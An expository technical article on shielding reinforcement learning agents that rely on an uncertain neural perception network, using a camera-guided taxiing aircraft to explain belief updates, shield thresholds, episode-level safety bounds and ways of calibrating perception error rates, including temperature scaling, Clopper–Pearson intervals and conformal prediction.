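# Shielding reinforcement learners that rely on uncertain neural perception

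## What a shield does and how a perception network can mislead it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent chooses an action, the environment responds with a new situation and a numerical reward, and the agent chooses again. Over many episodes (runs from a starting point to an end), the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action for each situation, to collect as much reward as it can. AlphaGo learned to play Go this way, and engineers have since applied the method to driving, manufacturing and healthcare.

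Trial and error is a poor way to learn when errors do damage, because the agent has to try actions without knowing which ones are harmful. Designers can subtract reward for unsafe actions, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that even an agent that makes the best decisions its knowledge allows may choose an unsafe action.

A shield is separate from the agent. In each state, it removes the actions that are unsafe under a safety rule, or makes them less likely, and leaves the agent free to choose among the rest. Engineers compute the shield from a definition of failure states and a model of how actions change the environment. They do not use the reward, so the shield stays the same when the agent's task changes.

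### States, actions and the shield

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every pair of a state and an action, the probability of each possible next state. These transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In the overview's example, a delivery drone moves on a grid of city blocks. From one cell near a building, the action "north" takes the drone one cell north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the south-west wind pushes it into the building. A policy assigns an action to each cell, and a shield lists the actions in each cell whose risk of a crash, including one several moves later, is low enough.

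A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of allowed actions (pre-shielding), or afterwards, by checking the chosen action and replacing it with a safe one if it is unsafe (post-shielding). Post-shielding is easier to add to an existing learning algorithm, but it can interfere with learning unless the algorithm credits the reward to the action that was carried out, rather than the one the agent chose.

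Both arrangements work during and after training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a demonstration with two drones on a grid, averaged over five runs. The shielded agent never broke the safety rule, and it reached a good policy in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took, because the shield already handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone. It is less clear whether the shield can be removed after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) allows for discarding it once the agent has learned an optimal policy. But the overview notes that a shielded agent need not learn the safety rule, because the shield enforces it. Such an agent may be unprotected once the shield is removed.

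The clean record in the drone demonstration depends on the shield having the exact positions of both drones. According to the overview, a shield can keep the agent out of a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

### A camera between the aircraft and the shield

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes an experimental system, developed by Boeing, that uses a camera to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. From a colour image of 360 × 200 pixels, a neural network named TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading relative to the centreline in degrees. A controller uses these two estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline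 to remain on the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the centreline because beyond that the aircraft becomes hard to manoeuvre.

Scarbro and colleagues modelled the task as a small Markov decision process. Position has five bands (on the centreline, left, right, far left, far right) and heading has three (straight, turned left, turned right), which gives 15 states besides failure. The agent can steer left, steer right or go straight, and the aircraft rolls forward in every case. The aircraft makes the chosen movement with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05, because of wind or a faulty actuator. The images came from a small wheeled robot in a simulator, so the example has the same structure as the real problem but is smaller in scale.

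TaxiNet is a perception network, a neural network that turns raw sensor data into an estimate of the safety-relevant state. Nobody can write down a usable formula for the images that a given position will produce in every light and weather, or for what the network will return for each. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced the camera and the network together with a table. For each true state *s*, the table gives the probability of each output *o*, written Z(*o* | *s*). This is the observation model. From 11,108 test images they obtained the following figures for heading:

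| True heading | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Turned left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| Turned right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network almost never misses a left turn, but it misses nearly half of all right turns and often outputs "left" for an aircraft that is pointing straight ahead.

An agent that has only these outputs to go on faces partial observability: it acts without access to the true state. What it can keep is a belief, a probability distribution over the true state given all its actions and observations so far. After an action *a* and an output *o*, Bayes' rule turns the old belief *b* into a new one, *b′*:

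$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s')\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'')\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s'')\,b(s)}$$

Here T(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*. The inner sum gives the probability of each state the aircraft could be in after the action, the factor Z weights each state by how likely the output is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

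Suppose an aircraft is known to be on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, and the agent goes straight on. Before the next image arrives, the heading is straight with probability 0.9 and turned left or right with probability 0.05 each. The network then outputs "left". Multiplying each probability by the matching entry in the "left" column of the table gives 0.9 × 0.304 = 0.274 for straight, 0.05 × 0.957 = 0.048 for left and 0.05 × 0.107 = 0.005 for right. Dividing these by their sum gives about 84, 15 and 2 per cent, so the aircraft is still most probably pointing straight ahead despite the network's output.

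A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process with a set of possible observations and an observation model. The taxiing problem becomes a POMDP when the 15 states are hidden and the agent receives only TaxiNet's outputs, drawn from tables like the one above. The model treats each output as independent of the others given the state, but a long shadow across the taxiway could cause the same misreading in consecutive images. Repeated readings would then carry less information than the formula implies.

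### Two wrong frames

The simplest way to join a shield to a perception network is to treat the network's best estimate as the true state and look up the actions allowed there. Suppose the shield allows an action if the risk of failure over the next few steps is at most 20 per cent, assuming the best possible steering afterwards. Scarbro and colleagues tested this tolerance, among others. With this shield, two misreadings have very different results in their model. In both frames, the heading is straight and the network reads it as straight.

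| True position | Network's output | Actions the shield allows | Actions safe in the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | On the centreline | Left, straight, right | Straight, right |
| On the centreline | Far left | Straight, right | Left, straight, right |

Every entry in the shield's list is correct, but when the aircraft is far left and the network places it on the centreline, the shield uses the centreline entry and allows a left turn. From the centreline, that turn would be reasonable, because the aircraft would move one band over with room to correct, at a risk of about 8 per cent. From the far left, the same turn takes the aircraft off the taxiway in that step with probability 0.9.

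If the network makes the reverse mistake, the shield removes a left turn that would have been acceptable. The agent then goes straight on or turns right, both of which are also acceptable where the aircraft really is.

The safety claim is that every action the shield allows is safe enough in the true state, so only the misreading that allows the fatal left turn breaks it. The shield can block safe actions without breaking the claim. But blocking too much slows the aircraft down or hampers learning, and in the extreme leaves the agent stuck with no allowed action. Scarbro and colleagues count getting stuck separately from failing because a stuck system can halt or call a human operator.

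A single misreading can make the shield both allow an unsafe action and block a safe one. If the aircraft is far left and the network places it far right, the shield allows the left turn that leaves the taxiway and blocks the right turn that leads back to the middle. Blocking an action is harmless only when the remaining actions are also safe in the true state.

### Three sources of error

The simplest source of error, shown in the frames above, is that the network misreads the state. These errors are tolerable if their frequency is known. A designer with the heading table can build a shield that allows for the network reading a right turn as "straight" in 38 per cent of images.

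The probabilities that a network returns can also be wrong. TaxiNet returns only two numbers, but the network that Scarbro and colleagues trained returns a probability for every band, which a shield can use to estimate the risk of an action. This works if the network is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the aircraft is actually in each band. Suppose that the network gives "far left" a probability of 3 per cent, but the aircraft is far left in 20 per cent of all images with that figure. A left turn that seems to carry a risk of about 3 per cent of immediately leaving the taxiway then carries a risk of 18 per cent. Such a network may still pick the right band most of the time, so a good accuracy score does not rule out poor calibration. These errors can also have effects beyond a single frame. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs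 with Visual Observations*, use an image classifier's probabilities to update the belief. This spares them from modelling the images but makes the belief depend on the classifier, so they add a measure of the classifier's uncertainty.

Finally, error rates that were right when measured may no longer hold because the observation model itself has changed, which is called deployment shift. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, tested TaxiNet's heading estimates on one set of bright images and one of dark images. Accuracy was 91.25 per cent on the bright set and 53.87 per cent on the dark one. A shield that relied on the bright figures would be badly wrong at dusk, and its own calculations would not reveal the error. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that deployment shift does not happen.

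An overall error rate can go out of date even when the light stays the same. In the heading table, the network is right on 70 per cent of all images, but it would be right on 96 per cent for an aircraft that spends its time turned left and only 52 per cent for one that spends its time turned right. A new policy or shield changes which states the aircraft visits, which changes the overall rate without changing any row of the table. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish this policy-induced shift from deployment shift because a shield that uses the separate rows, unlike one that uses an overall rate, can withstand policy-induced shift without new data.

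### Three kinds of promise

Researchers who call a shield safe may mean quite different things. The weakest guarantee covers only the current step, where the action that the shield allows is safe enough with at least a stated probability. Scarbro and colleagues aim for a guarantee of this kind. It means only that, after the allowed action, there very probably exists a way of steering that keeps the risk low, provided that the network makes no mistakes from then on. They do not prove even this for their shield, because the labelled images they used to set it up do not come from the states that the shielded aircraft would visit.

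A promise for a whole episode bounds the probability of any failure between the start and some final step. This is what a passenger would care about, but a one-step promise may guarantee little over a whole episode, because small risks add up. If the aircraft is guaranteed only a 95 per cent chance of staying safe at each step, given that it has been safe so far, then its guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. The aircraft may do far better in practice, but a guaranteed minimum of 36 per cent offers little assurance.

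The remaining kind of guarantee concerns the calibration data, the labelled images used to estimate the network's error rates. The data are finite, and an unlucky sample makes the network look better than it is. Scarbro and Mangal therefore put an interval around each entry of the observation model. With a chosen probability over the random draw of the data, say 95 per cent, the resulting shield keeps the aircraft safe for a whole episode with at least a certain probability. At 95 per cent, up to one sample in twenty may give at least one interval that misses the true value. The episode guarantee does not hold for a shield built from such a sample, and the team cannot tell from the data that it has drawn one. The 95 per cent also does not cover changes after calibration. If dusk pushes an error rate outside its interval, the guarantee does not hold for that flight, even if the original intervals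 were correct.

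## Computing the allowed actions as if the true state were known

The first step in building a shield for the taxiing aircraft is to compute a table of the actions allowed in each true state, as if the agent always knew its state. Scarbro and Mangal deliberately keep this table, called the perfect-perception shield, separate from the treatment of perception. A shield computed directly on beliefs would have to cover a continuous range of probability distributions instead of 15 states, and with uncertain error rates the calculation soon becomes too large. The table also does not depend on images, so it stays the same if the camera is replaced or the network is retrained.

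### The safety rule and the state variables

A safety rule must define which states count as failures. For taxiing, these are the states outside the limits on position and heading. Some rules also depend on time, such as "reach the target within 30 minutes". To apply these rules, the designer adds the elapsed time to the state, so that failure can be determined from the state alone.

The designer can drop any state variable that does not affect failure. In the drone example of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, these include the temperature and the delivery address. The aircraft's destination does not affect whether it stays on the taxiway, so only its position and heading remain.

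The designer must then decide how finely to divide these two variables. With a coarse division, the model gives every aircraft in the "far left" band the same chance of leaving the taxiway, whether it has just entered the band or is about to roll off the edge. A finer division describes the movement better, and the table is still feasible to compute because the work grows only in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps of lookahead.

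Dividing position and heading into more bands makes perception harder. The network can place the aircraft on the wrong side of each new boundary, and the same labelled images have to cover more states. Scarbro and colleagues set aside 15 per cent of their 5,500 images for calibration, which is 825 images, or an average of 55 per state. Doubling the number of bands for both position and heading would give 60 states with about 14 images each.

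### The risk of an action

Scarbro and colleagues define the risk of an action as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible for *n* further steps, where *n* is the lookahead.

The calculation works backwards from the end. Let V<sub>k</sub>(*s*) be the lowest achievable probability of failure within *k* steps from state *s*. It is 1 in every failure state. In every other state, V<sub>0</sub>(*s*) is 0, and for larger *k*

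$$V_k(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_{k-1}(s')$$

The sum averages the risk over the states that action *a* may lead to, and the minimum picks the safest action. After *n* rounds, the risk of each action is

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_n(s')$$

For the taxiing model with a lookahead of five steps, this gives the following risks for an aircraft that points straight ahead:

| True position | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
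|---|---|---|---|
| On the centreline | 8.1% | 2.8% | 8.1% |
| Left | 18.3% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| Far left | 91.0% | 15.9% | 12.6% |

With the same 20 per cent limit, the shield allows all three actions both on the centreline and in the left band, so a network that confuses these positions does no harm in that frame. The designer still cannot merge the two positions before the calculation, because an aircraft in the left band is closer to the edge and so its risks are higher.

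The 8.1 per cent for a left turn from the centreline holds only if the agent then straightens up. The shield does not force it to, since the agent may again choose any allowed action at the next step.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold allows an action if its risk is at most a fixed number λ. A relative threshold compares the action with the safest one available in the same state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) describes a common version that allows an action if δ times its risk is at most the risk of the safest action, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an allowed action can be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

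In the table above, this rule blocks both turns from the centreline because 8.1 per cent is more than twice 2.8 per cent. From the far left, it allows going straight at a risk of 15.9 per cent because the safest action there has a risk of 12.6 per cent. The relative shield is therefore stricter when the aircraft has room to spare than when it is near the edge.

A relative threshold always allows at least one action, the safest, but it does not limit the risk of a step. If every action in some state has a 90 per cent risk, they all pass. Scarbro and colleagues say this is why relative shields give no bound on risk over the episode, and they use an absolute threshold instead.

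### A bound for the whole episode

With an absolute threshold, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of failure within *n′* steps is at most

$$1-(1-\lambda)^{n'}$$

The theorem assumes that the agent has perfect perception. It also assumes that the shield allows at least one action in the starting state (a safe start) and that the agent never reaches a state, other than failure, in which the shield allows none (never stuck).

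The proof bounds the probability of survival one step at a time. The risk of an allowed action includes the chance of failing in that step and is at most λ, so an agent that has survived so far and takes an allowed action survives the step with probability at least 1 − λ. Because the agent never gets stuck, it can then choose another allowed action, and the same argument applies. After *n′* steps, the probability of survival is at least (1 − λ) to the power *n′*. The agent may use a different policy at every step, so the bound also covers an agent that is still learning.

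With λ = 0.01, the bound reaches 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 per cent, after 30 steps. To lower it to 1 per cent, the designer would need a λ of about 0.0003.

The taxiing model cannot meet even λ = 0.01. The safest action at the start, going straight along the centreline, has a risk of 2.8 per cent, so the aircraft would have no allowed action and the assumption of a safe start would fail. The strictest threshold that Scarbro and colleagues tested was 0.1, for which the bound on the probability of failure over 30 steps is 96 per cent. This is almost no guarantee, even before accounting for the network's errors. With the safest steering throughout, however, the aircraft has about a 2 per cent probability of failing within five steps, far below the bound of 41 per cent for λ = 0.1.

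However, no better formula is possible for systems in general. For example, an agent might be able to wait without risk or take a gamble that fails with probability λ and otherwise returns it to the same state. The shield allows the gamble every time, because the agent could always wait afterwards. An agent that gambles at every step reaches the bound exactly. A longer lookahead does not help here, which is why *n* does not appear in the formula.

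Lookahead can matter a great deal in a particular system. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) varied it from 6 to 200 steps in five simulated tasks. In one task, an agent must collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. The share of unsafe episodes under the final policy fell from 47.1 per cent at 6 steps to 1.5 per cent at 200, but the average reward also fell, from 24.61 to 1.24. In another task, which involved avoiding another aircraft, the share of unsafe episodes stayed at about 8 per cent for all lookahead lengths.

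A designer might prefer to have the shield enforce a limit on the chance of failure over the whole episode, say 20 per cent, but a table with one entry per state does not record which risks the agent has already taken. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent passes three points. It can take or avoid a 10 per cent chance of failure at each of the first two, and cannot avoid one at the third. Its total risk is 19 per cent if it takes one of the optional risks and 27.1 per cent if it takes both, so whether the shield should allow the risk at the second point depends on what the agent did at the first.

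Even a shield that remembers the history may have to change some safe policies to enforce a limit on the probability of failure. Suppose that an agent enters one of two rooms at random, with equal probability, that each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and that the limit is 50 per cent. An agent that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, whichever room it is. To leave all such agents unchanged, the shield must allow the fatal action in both rooms, but then it also allows an agent that takes it in both and always fails. Heck and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. They propose a pessimistic shield, which enforces the limit by assuming the worst about the paths the agent did not take.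 In their experiments, it allowed no more than a shield that permits only the safest actions.

### Getting stuck with perfect perception

That the agent never gets stuck is a strong assumption. Suppose a side lane ends in a ditch six moves after the aircraft enters it, and the aircraft can neither stop nor turn back. With a lookahead of five moves, the shield computes zero risk for entering the lane, because the next five moves are harmless. One move later, the ditch is within the lookahead and every action leads to certain failure, so the shield allows none. With a lookahead of six, the shield would have blocked the entry.

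Averaging can have the same effect. Suppose that an action leads with probability 0.95 to a state where even the safest action has a risk of 10.5 per cent, and otherwise to a state without risk. The action's risk is then just under 10 per cent, so a shield with λ = 0.1 allows it, but 19 times out of 20 the agent arrives in a state with no allowed action. Scarbro and colleagues construct a system in which the probability of getting stuck can be arbitrarily close to 1, so there is no general bound below 1. The designer has to check each system for reachable stuck states, and may be able to remove them by changing λ or the lookahead.

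If a stuck aircraft can safely stop on the taxiway, the bound on failure still holds, because the episode ends without a failure. A drone in the air cannot safely stop in this way. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a fixed fallback, such as landing, or the safest action available. But the safest action may exceed λ, and the bound does not cover steps where it does.

### Invariant sets

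Scarbro and Mangal mainly use another construction, which starts from a set of states instead of a risk for each action. In an invariant set *C*, every state offers a way of acting that keeps the agent inside *C* for a given number of steps with at least a given probability. The shield then allows an action if the next state lies in *C* with probability at least γ:

$$\sum_{s' \in C} T(s,a,s') \ge \gamma$$

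In the taxiing model, *C* could contain every state except failure and the two in which the aircraft is at the far left or far right and turned outwards. With γ = 0.9, every state in *C* has at least one allowed action. For example, an aircraft in the left band that is turned left may only turn right, which keeps it in *C* with probability exactly 0.9. Going straight would very probably take it to the far left, still turned left, which is a state outside *C*.

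The check looks only one step ahead because *C* is chosen to account for later steps. An agent inside *C* always has at least one allowed action. A suitable set is harder to find when γ is high, and in the taxiing model none exists for γ = 0.95. The per-step guarantees also multiply as before, so with γ = 0.9 the guaranteed probability of staying in *C* for 30 steps is only 4 per cent. However, leaving *C* does not necessarily mean failing.

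Both constructions produce a table of the allowed actions for each true state. The methods Scarbro and Mangal add for imperfect perception work with either construction.

### When the transition probabilities are learned too

So far, we have assumed the designer knows how often wind or a faulty actuator changes the aircraft's movement. In practice, the designer has to estimate these probabilities from data, and a shield that treats the estimates as exact may allow actions that are too risky. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses data collected beforehand to construct sets of possible values for the transition probabilities. These sets contain the true values with a chosen confidence. The shield then computes every risk using the worst values in the sets.

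Their shield also uses a violation budget to enforce a limit for the whole episode. The agent starts with a budget equal to the permitted probability of failure and, with each action, assigns a budget to every possible next state. The worst-case average of these budgets may not exceed the agent's remaining budget, and each state must receive at least the lowest risk achievable there. In the example with two rooms, the agent would have to assign 100 per cent to one room and nothing to the other before it knew which one it would enter. Because the agent has to declare in advance where it will take its risks, the shield can admit every policy that is safe under the worst-case values and no others, despite the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues.

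Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. They estimate the probabilities while the agent learns and recompute the shield at intervals. If an action's estimated risk is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it. When no action meets the limit, their shield allows the actions that are close to the safest.

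A robust shield can prevent its own improvement because the agent never collects data on the actions the shield blocks. Brorholt and colleagues therefore have the agent pick a random action in 5 per cent of steps, including actions the shield would block, which leaves those steps unprotected. Even so, in most of their tasks the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. The robust version did not always produce the safer policy. In the task with the other aircraft, the agent found a mediocre route early on, and the shield then kept it on that route because there were too few data to show that other routes were safer.

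## Measuring how often the perception network is wrong

The perfect-perception shield lists the allowed actions for each true state, but the aircraft has only the network's output. To relate outputs to true states, the designer has to measure the network's errors on labelled images it was not trained on. Three common methods are to correct the network's probabilities until they match observed frequencies, to estimate how often the network misreads each true state, and to turn each output into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

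The taxiing study provides one data set for comparing all three. Scarbro and colleagues placed their simulated robot at random on the taxiway and recorded its true position and heading with each of the 5,500 images. They used 60 per cent of the images for training, 10 per cent for validation, 15 per cent for testing and the remaining 825 for calibration, with the same mix of states in each part. For simplicity, the calculations below assume that each of the 15 states has 55 calibration images.

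### Calibrated probabilities

The taxiing network returns a probability for each of the five position bands and each of the three headings. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which deals with robots that act on camera images and written instructions, gives the formal condition for such figures to be calibrated. Let C be the stated confidence, and let Y be 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

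$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \in [0,1]$$

In trials where the robot reports 80 per cent confidence, it should succeed 80 per cent of the time. For the taxiing network, success means assigning the highest probability to the true band.

To check the condition, the designer groups the images by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of images that the network reads correctly. A reliability diagram plots these pairs. The points lie on the diagonal if the network is calibrated and below it if the network is overconfident. Suppose the 825 images give these figures for position:

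| Confidence | Images | Average confidence | Read correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 150 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| 80% to 95% | 225 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Above 95% | 450 | 99% | 92% | 7 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of images in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

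Here B<sub>m</sub> is a group of images, *n* is the total number of images, acc is the group's share of correct readings, and conf is its average confidence. For the table above, the result is about 7.5 percentage points.

With so few images, some of these gaps may be due to chance. The share of correct readings in the lowest group has a standard error of 4 points, so its 5-point gap may not be real. The 7-point gap in the highest group is more than five times its standard error and is almost certainly real. But that group has only about 30 images per state, too few to show whether the overconfidence affects all states or just some of them.

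The usual expected calibration error also omits much of what a shield needs, because it checks only the band with the highest probability. The fatal left turn depends on the small probability that the network gives to "far left" when it places the aircraft on the centreline. The designer should therefore draw a separate diagram for each band, grouping the images by the probability the network gives that band, even when another band is more probable.

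The most common repair is temperature scaling. The network first computes a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>* for each band and then converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number T before the conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that neural classifiers tend to be overconfident, so the best T is typically above 1, which spreads the probabilities more evenly. The designer chooses T using held-out images, either to minimise the expected calibration error or to make the true labels most likely.

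Suppose the network gives an image the position probabilities in the first row below. With T = 2, they change as follows:

| | Centreline | Left | Far left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 90.0% | 6.0% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| T = 2 | 63.0% | 16.3% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 3.6% |

The best guess is the same, but the probability of "far left" has almost quadrupled.

Fitting a single temperature takes little data, so the 550 validation images could be used for it. But one temperature cannot correct a network that is overconfident in one position band and underconfident in another. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes more flexible versions, such as a separate temperature for each class or a matrix that multiplies the raw scores. With five position bands, the matrix has 25 entries, so fitting it takes more images.

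*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had worsened even as networks made fewer classification errors, and that temperature scaling, the simplest remedy, was often the most effective. Later work shows that calibration error varies in both direction and size from one network to another. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), large general-purpose models that match images with text, such as CLIP, are underconfident and return nearly uniform probabilities, while smaller task-specific classifiers become somewhat overconfident when the images change. The paper refits the temperature for each new set of images, without labels, by bringing the large model's probabilities as close as possible to the small classifier's. The rescaled probabilities may therefore inherit some of the small classifier's overconfidence.

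In an extreme case, the stated confidence carries no information about whether an answer is correct. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about images. The model's confidence averaged 99.9 per cent and was never below 90 per cent, but only 55.6 per cent of its answers were correct. The expected calibration error was 0.443, or about 44 percentage points. The paper cautions that this result may partly reflect how it computed confidence from very short answers.

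Lowering every confidence to 55.6 per cent would reduce the calibration error on these questions to zero, but the confidences would still not help a shield distinguish good readings from bad ones. The designer should therefore also use a measure that rewards this distinction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) checks its results with two such measures: the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a low probability for the true class, and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth.

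Temperature scaling does not bound the error that remains after correction. The corrected probabilities also depend on how common each state was in the data, and that frequency changes with the agent's policy.

### Intervals on the error rates for each state

An observation model avoids this dependence because it treats each true state separately. To estimate the model, the designer counts how often the network returns each output *o* for images of state *s*. The counts form a confusion matrix, here with 15 rows and 15 columns. Dividing each count by 55 gives the estimated rates.

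These estimates are least reliable for rare errors. Suppose the network reads none of the 55 images of a far-left state as "on the centreline", so the estimated rate of this error is zero. A network that makes this mistake 3 per cent of the time would still have a 19 per cent chance of not making it in 55 images. If the agent used this zero in its belief update, it would rule out the far-left state whenever the network returned "on the centreline".

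Scarbro and Mangal therefore put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each entry. Let *n* be the number of images of the state, *k* the number with the output in question, and α the permitted probability that the interval misses the true rate. The upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer such outputs would occur with probability α/2. The lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more would occur with probability α/2. If *k* is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is

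$$1 - \left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/n}$$

With 55 images and α = 0.05, this is 6.5 per cent.

This interval is valid for one entry, but a shield that uses the whole table needs all 225 to be right. If each interval missed with a probability of 5 per cent, about 11 of them would be wrong on average. Scarbro and Mangal use a union bound, which says that the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep the sum at 5 per cent, each entry gets an α of 0.05/225, or about 0.02 per cent. The intervals become much wider:

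| Misreadings in 55 images | Estimated rate | Interval for one entry | Interval when all 225 must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 6.5% | 0% to 15.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.05% to 9.7% | 0% to 19.2% |
| 5 | 9.1% | 3.0% to 20.0% | 0.9% to 31.0% |

Scarbro and Mangal point out that the union bound is conservative. It allows for any dependence between the entries, although the counts in a row are linked because, with a fixed number of images, more of one output means fewer of the others. They mention that a designer who could assume independent misses could use a larger α for each entry. In this example, that would lower the upper limit for a count of zero only from 15.3 to 15.2 per cent.

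Requiring the probabilities in each row to add up to one helps more, and Scarbro and Mangal build this constraint into their model. If the network reads all 55 images of a state correctly, the interval for the correct output starts at 84.7 per cent. The 14 possible misreadings of that state can then have a total probability of at most 15.3 per cent, whereas their separate upper limits add up to 214 per cent.

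Scarbro and Mangal use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which have at least the stated coverage for every sample size and every true rate. Wilson intervals are narrower but would not support the same guarantee, because in small samples they can contain the true rate less often than stated, especially when it is close to zero or one. The misreadings that could take the aircraft off the taxiway should have rates close to zero.

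The intervals narrow slowly as the designer adds images. To bring the upper limit for a count of zero down to 1 per cent, the designer needs 368 images of the state if only one entry's interval must hold. If the intervals for all 225 entries must hold together, the designer needs 906 images of each state, or 13,590 for all 15 states. With the finer grid of 60 states, the table would have 3,600 entries, and the 825 images would give an upper limit of 57 per cent for a count of zero.

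A designer who is short of images could estimate the position and heading errors separately. This leaves only 34 entries, with 165 images for each position band and 275 for each heading, and the upper limits for a count of zero fall to 4.3 and 2.6 per cent. But this is valid only if position errors do not depend on heading, heading errors do not depend on position, and the two kinds of error are independent. If an aircraft at the far left is harder to locate when it is turned outwards, the combined rate for "far left" depends on how many of the far-left images show it turned that way.

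All these calculations require the images of a state to be independent samples of what the camera sees in that state. A hundred consecutive frames from one run along the taxiway therefore provide much less information than a hundred separate images. How often each state appears in the data affects the width of the intervals but not their validity.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can work with less data because it controls one overall error rate instead of 225 separate ones. It starts from a score that measures how badly a state fits the network's output. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the network gives to the state. In the taxiing example, that probability could be the product of the probabilities for position and heading. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain how to obtain a guaranteed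 bound from such scores. Applied to K calibration images, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the score of the true state for each image.
2. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a permitted probability of a miss, δ, and take the score with rank (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new image, return every state whose score is at most the threshold.

With 825 images and 95 per cent coverage, the rank is 826 × 0.95 = 784.7, so the threshold is the 785th smallest score. If this score is 0.95, the prediction set contains every state with a probability of at least 5 per cent. For the image in the temperature example, without rescaling and with a heading that is almost certainly straight, the set contains the centreline and the left band but not "far left", which has a probability of 3 per cent. At 99 per cent coverage, the threshold is the 818th smallest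 score. If that score were 0.98, the set would also include "far left".

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 826. The probability that it is at or below the threshold is therefore at least 785/826, or just over 95 per cent. Lindemann and colleagues add that if the scores have a continuous distribution, the coverage exceeds the chosen level by at most 1/(K + 1), here about 0.1 percentage points.

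This argument does not require the network to be accurate or calibrated. A poor network has the same coverage as a good one but typically needs larger sets to reach it. However, the designer must make all other choices on different images. If the designer fitted a temperature to the same 825 images, the new image would be the only one of the 826 not used in the fit, so its rank would no longer be equally likely to take every value. The separate validation images avoid this problem.

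The same procedure works for continuous states. The score is the distance between the network's estimate and the true value, and the threshold becomes an error radius. If the 785th smallest position error is 1.2 metres and the network places the aircraft 7 metres to the left of the centreline, the prediction set runs from 5.8 to 8.2 metres, which includes positions beyond the 8-metre limit.

The 95 per cent figure is a probability over random draws of both the calibration images and the new image. For any particular calibration set, the coverage is a fixed but unknown number. With 825 independent images and no tied scores, the coverage usually lies between about 93.5 and 96.5 per cent.

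### Coverage on average, in each state and for each image

Prediction sets with an average coverage of 95 per cent can still miss the true state much more often in some states than in others. If all 15 states are equally common, the sets could contain the true state every time in 14 of them and only 25 per cent of the time in the last, and the average would still be 95 per cent. The guarantee would be correct but of little use if the last state were the one where the aircraft is at the far left and turned outwards.

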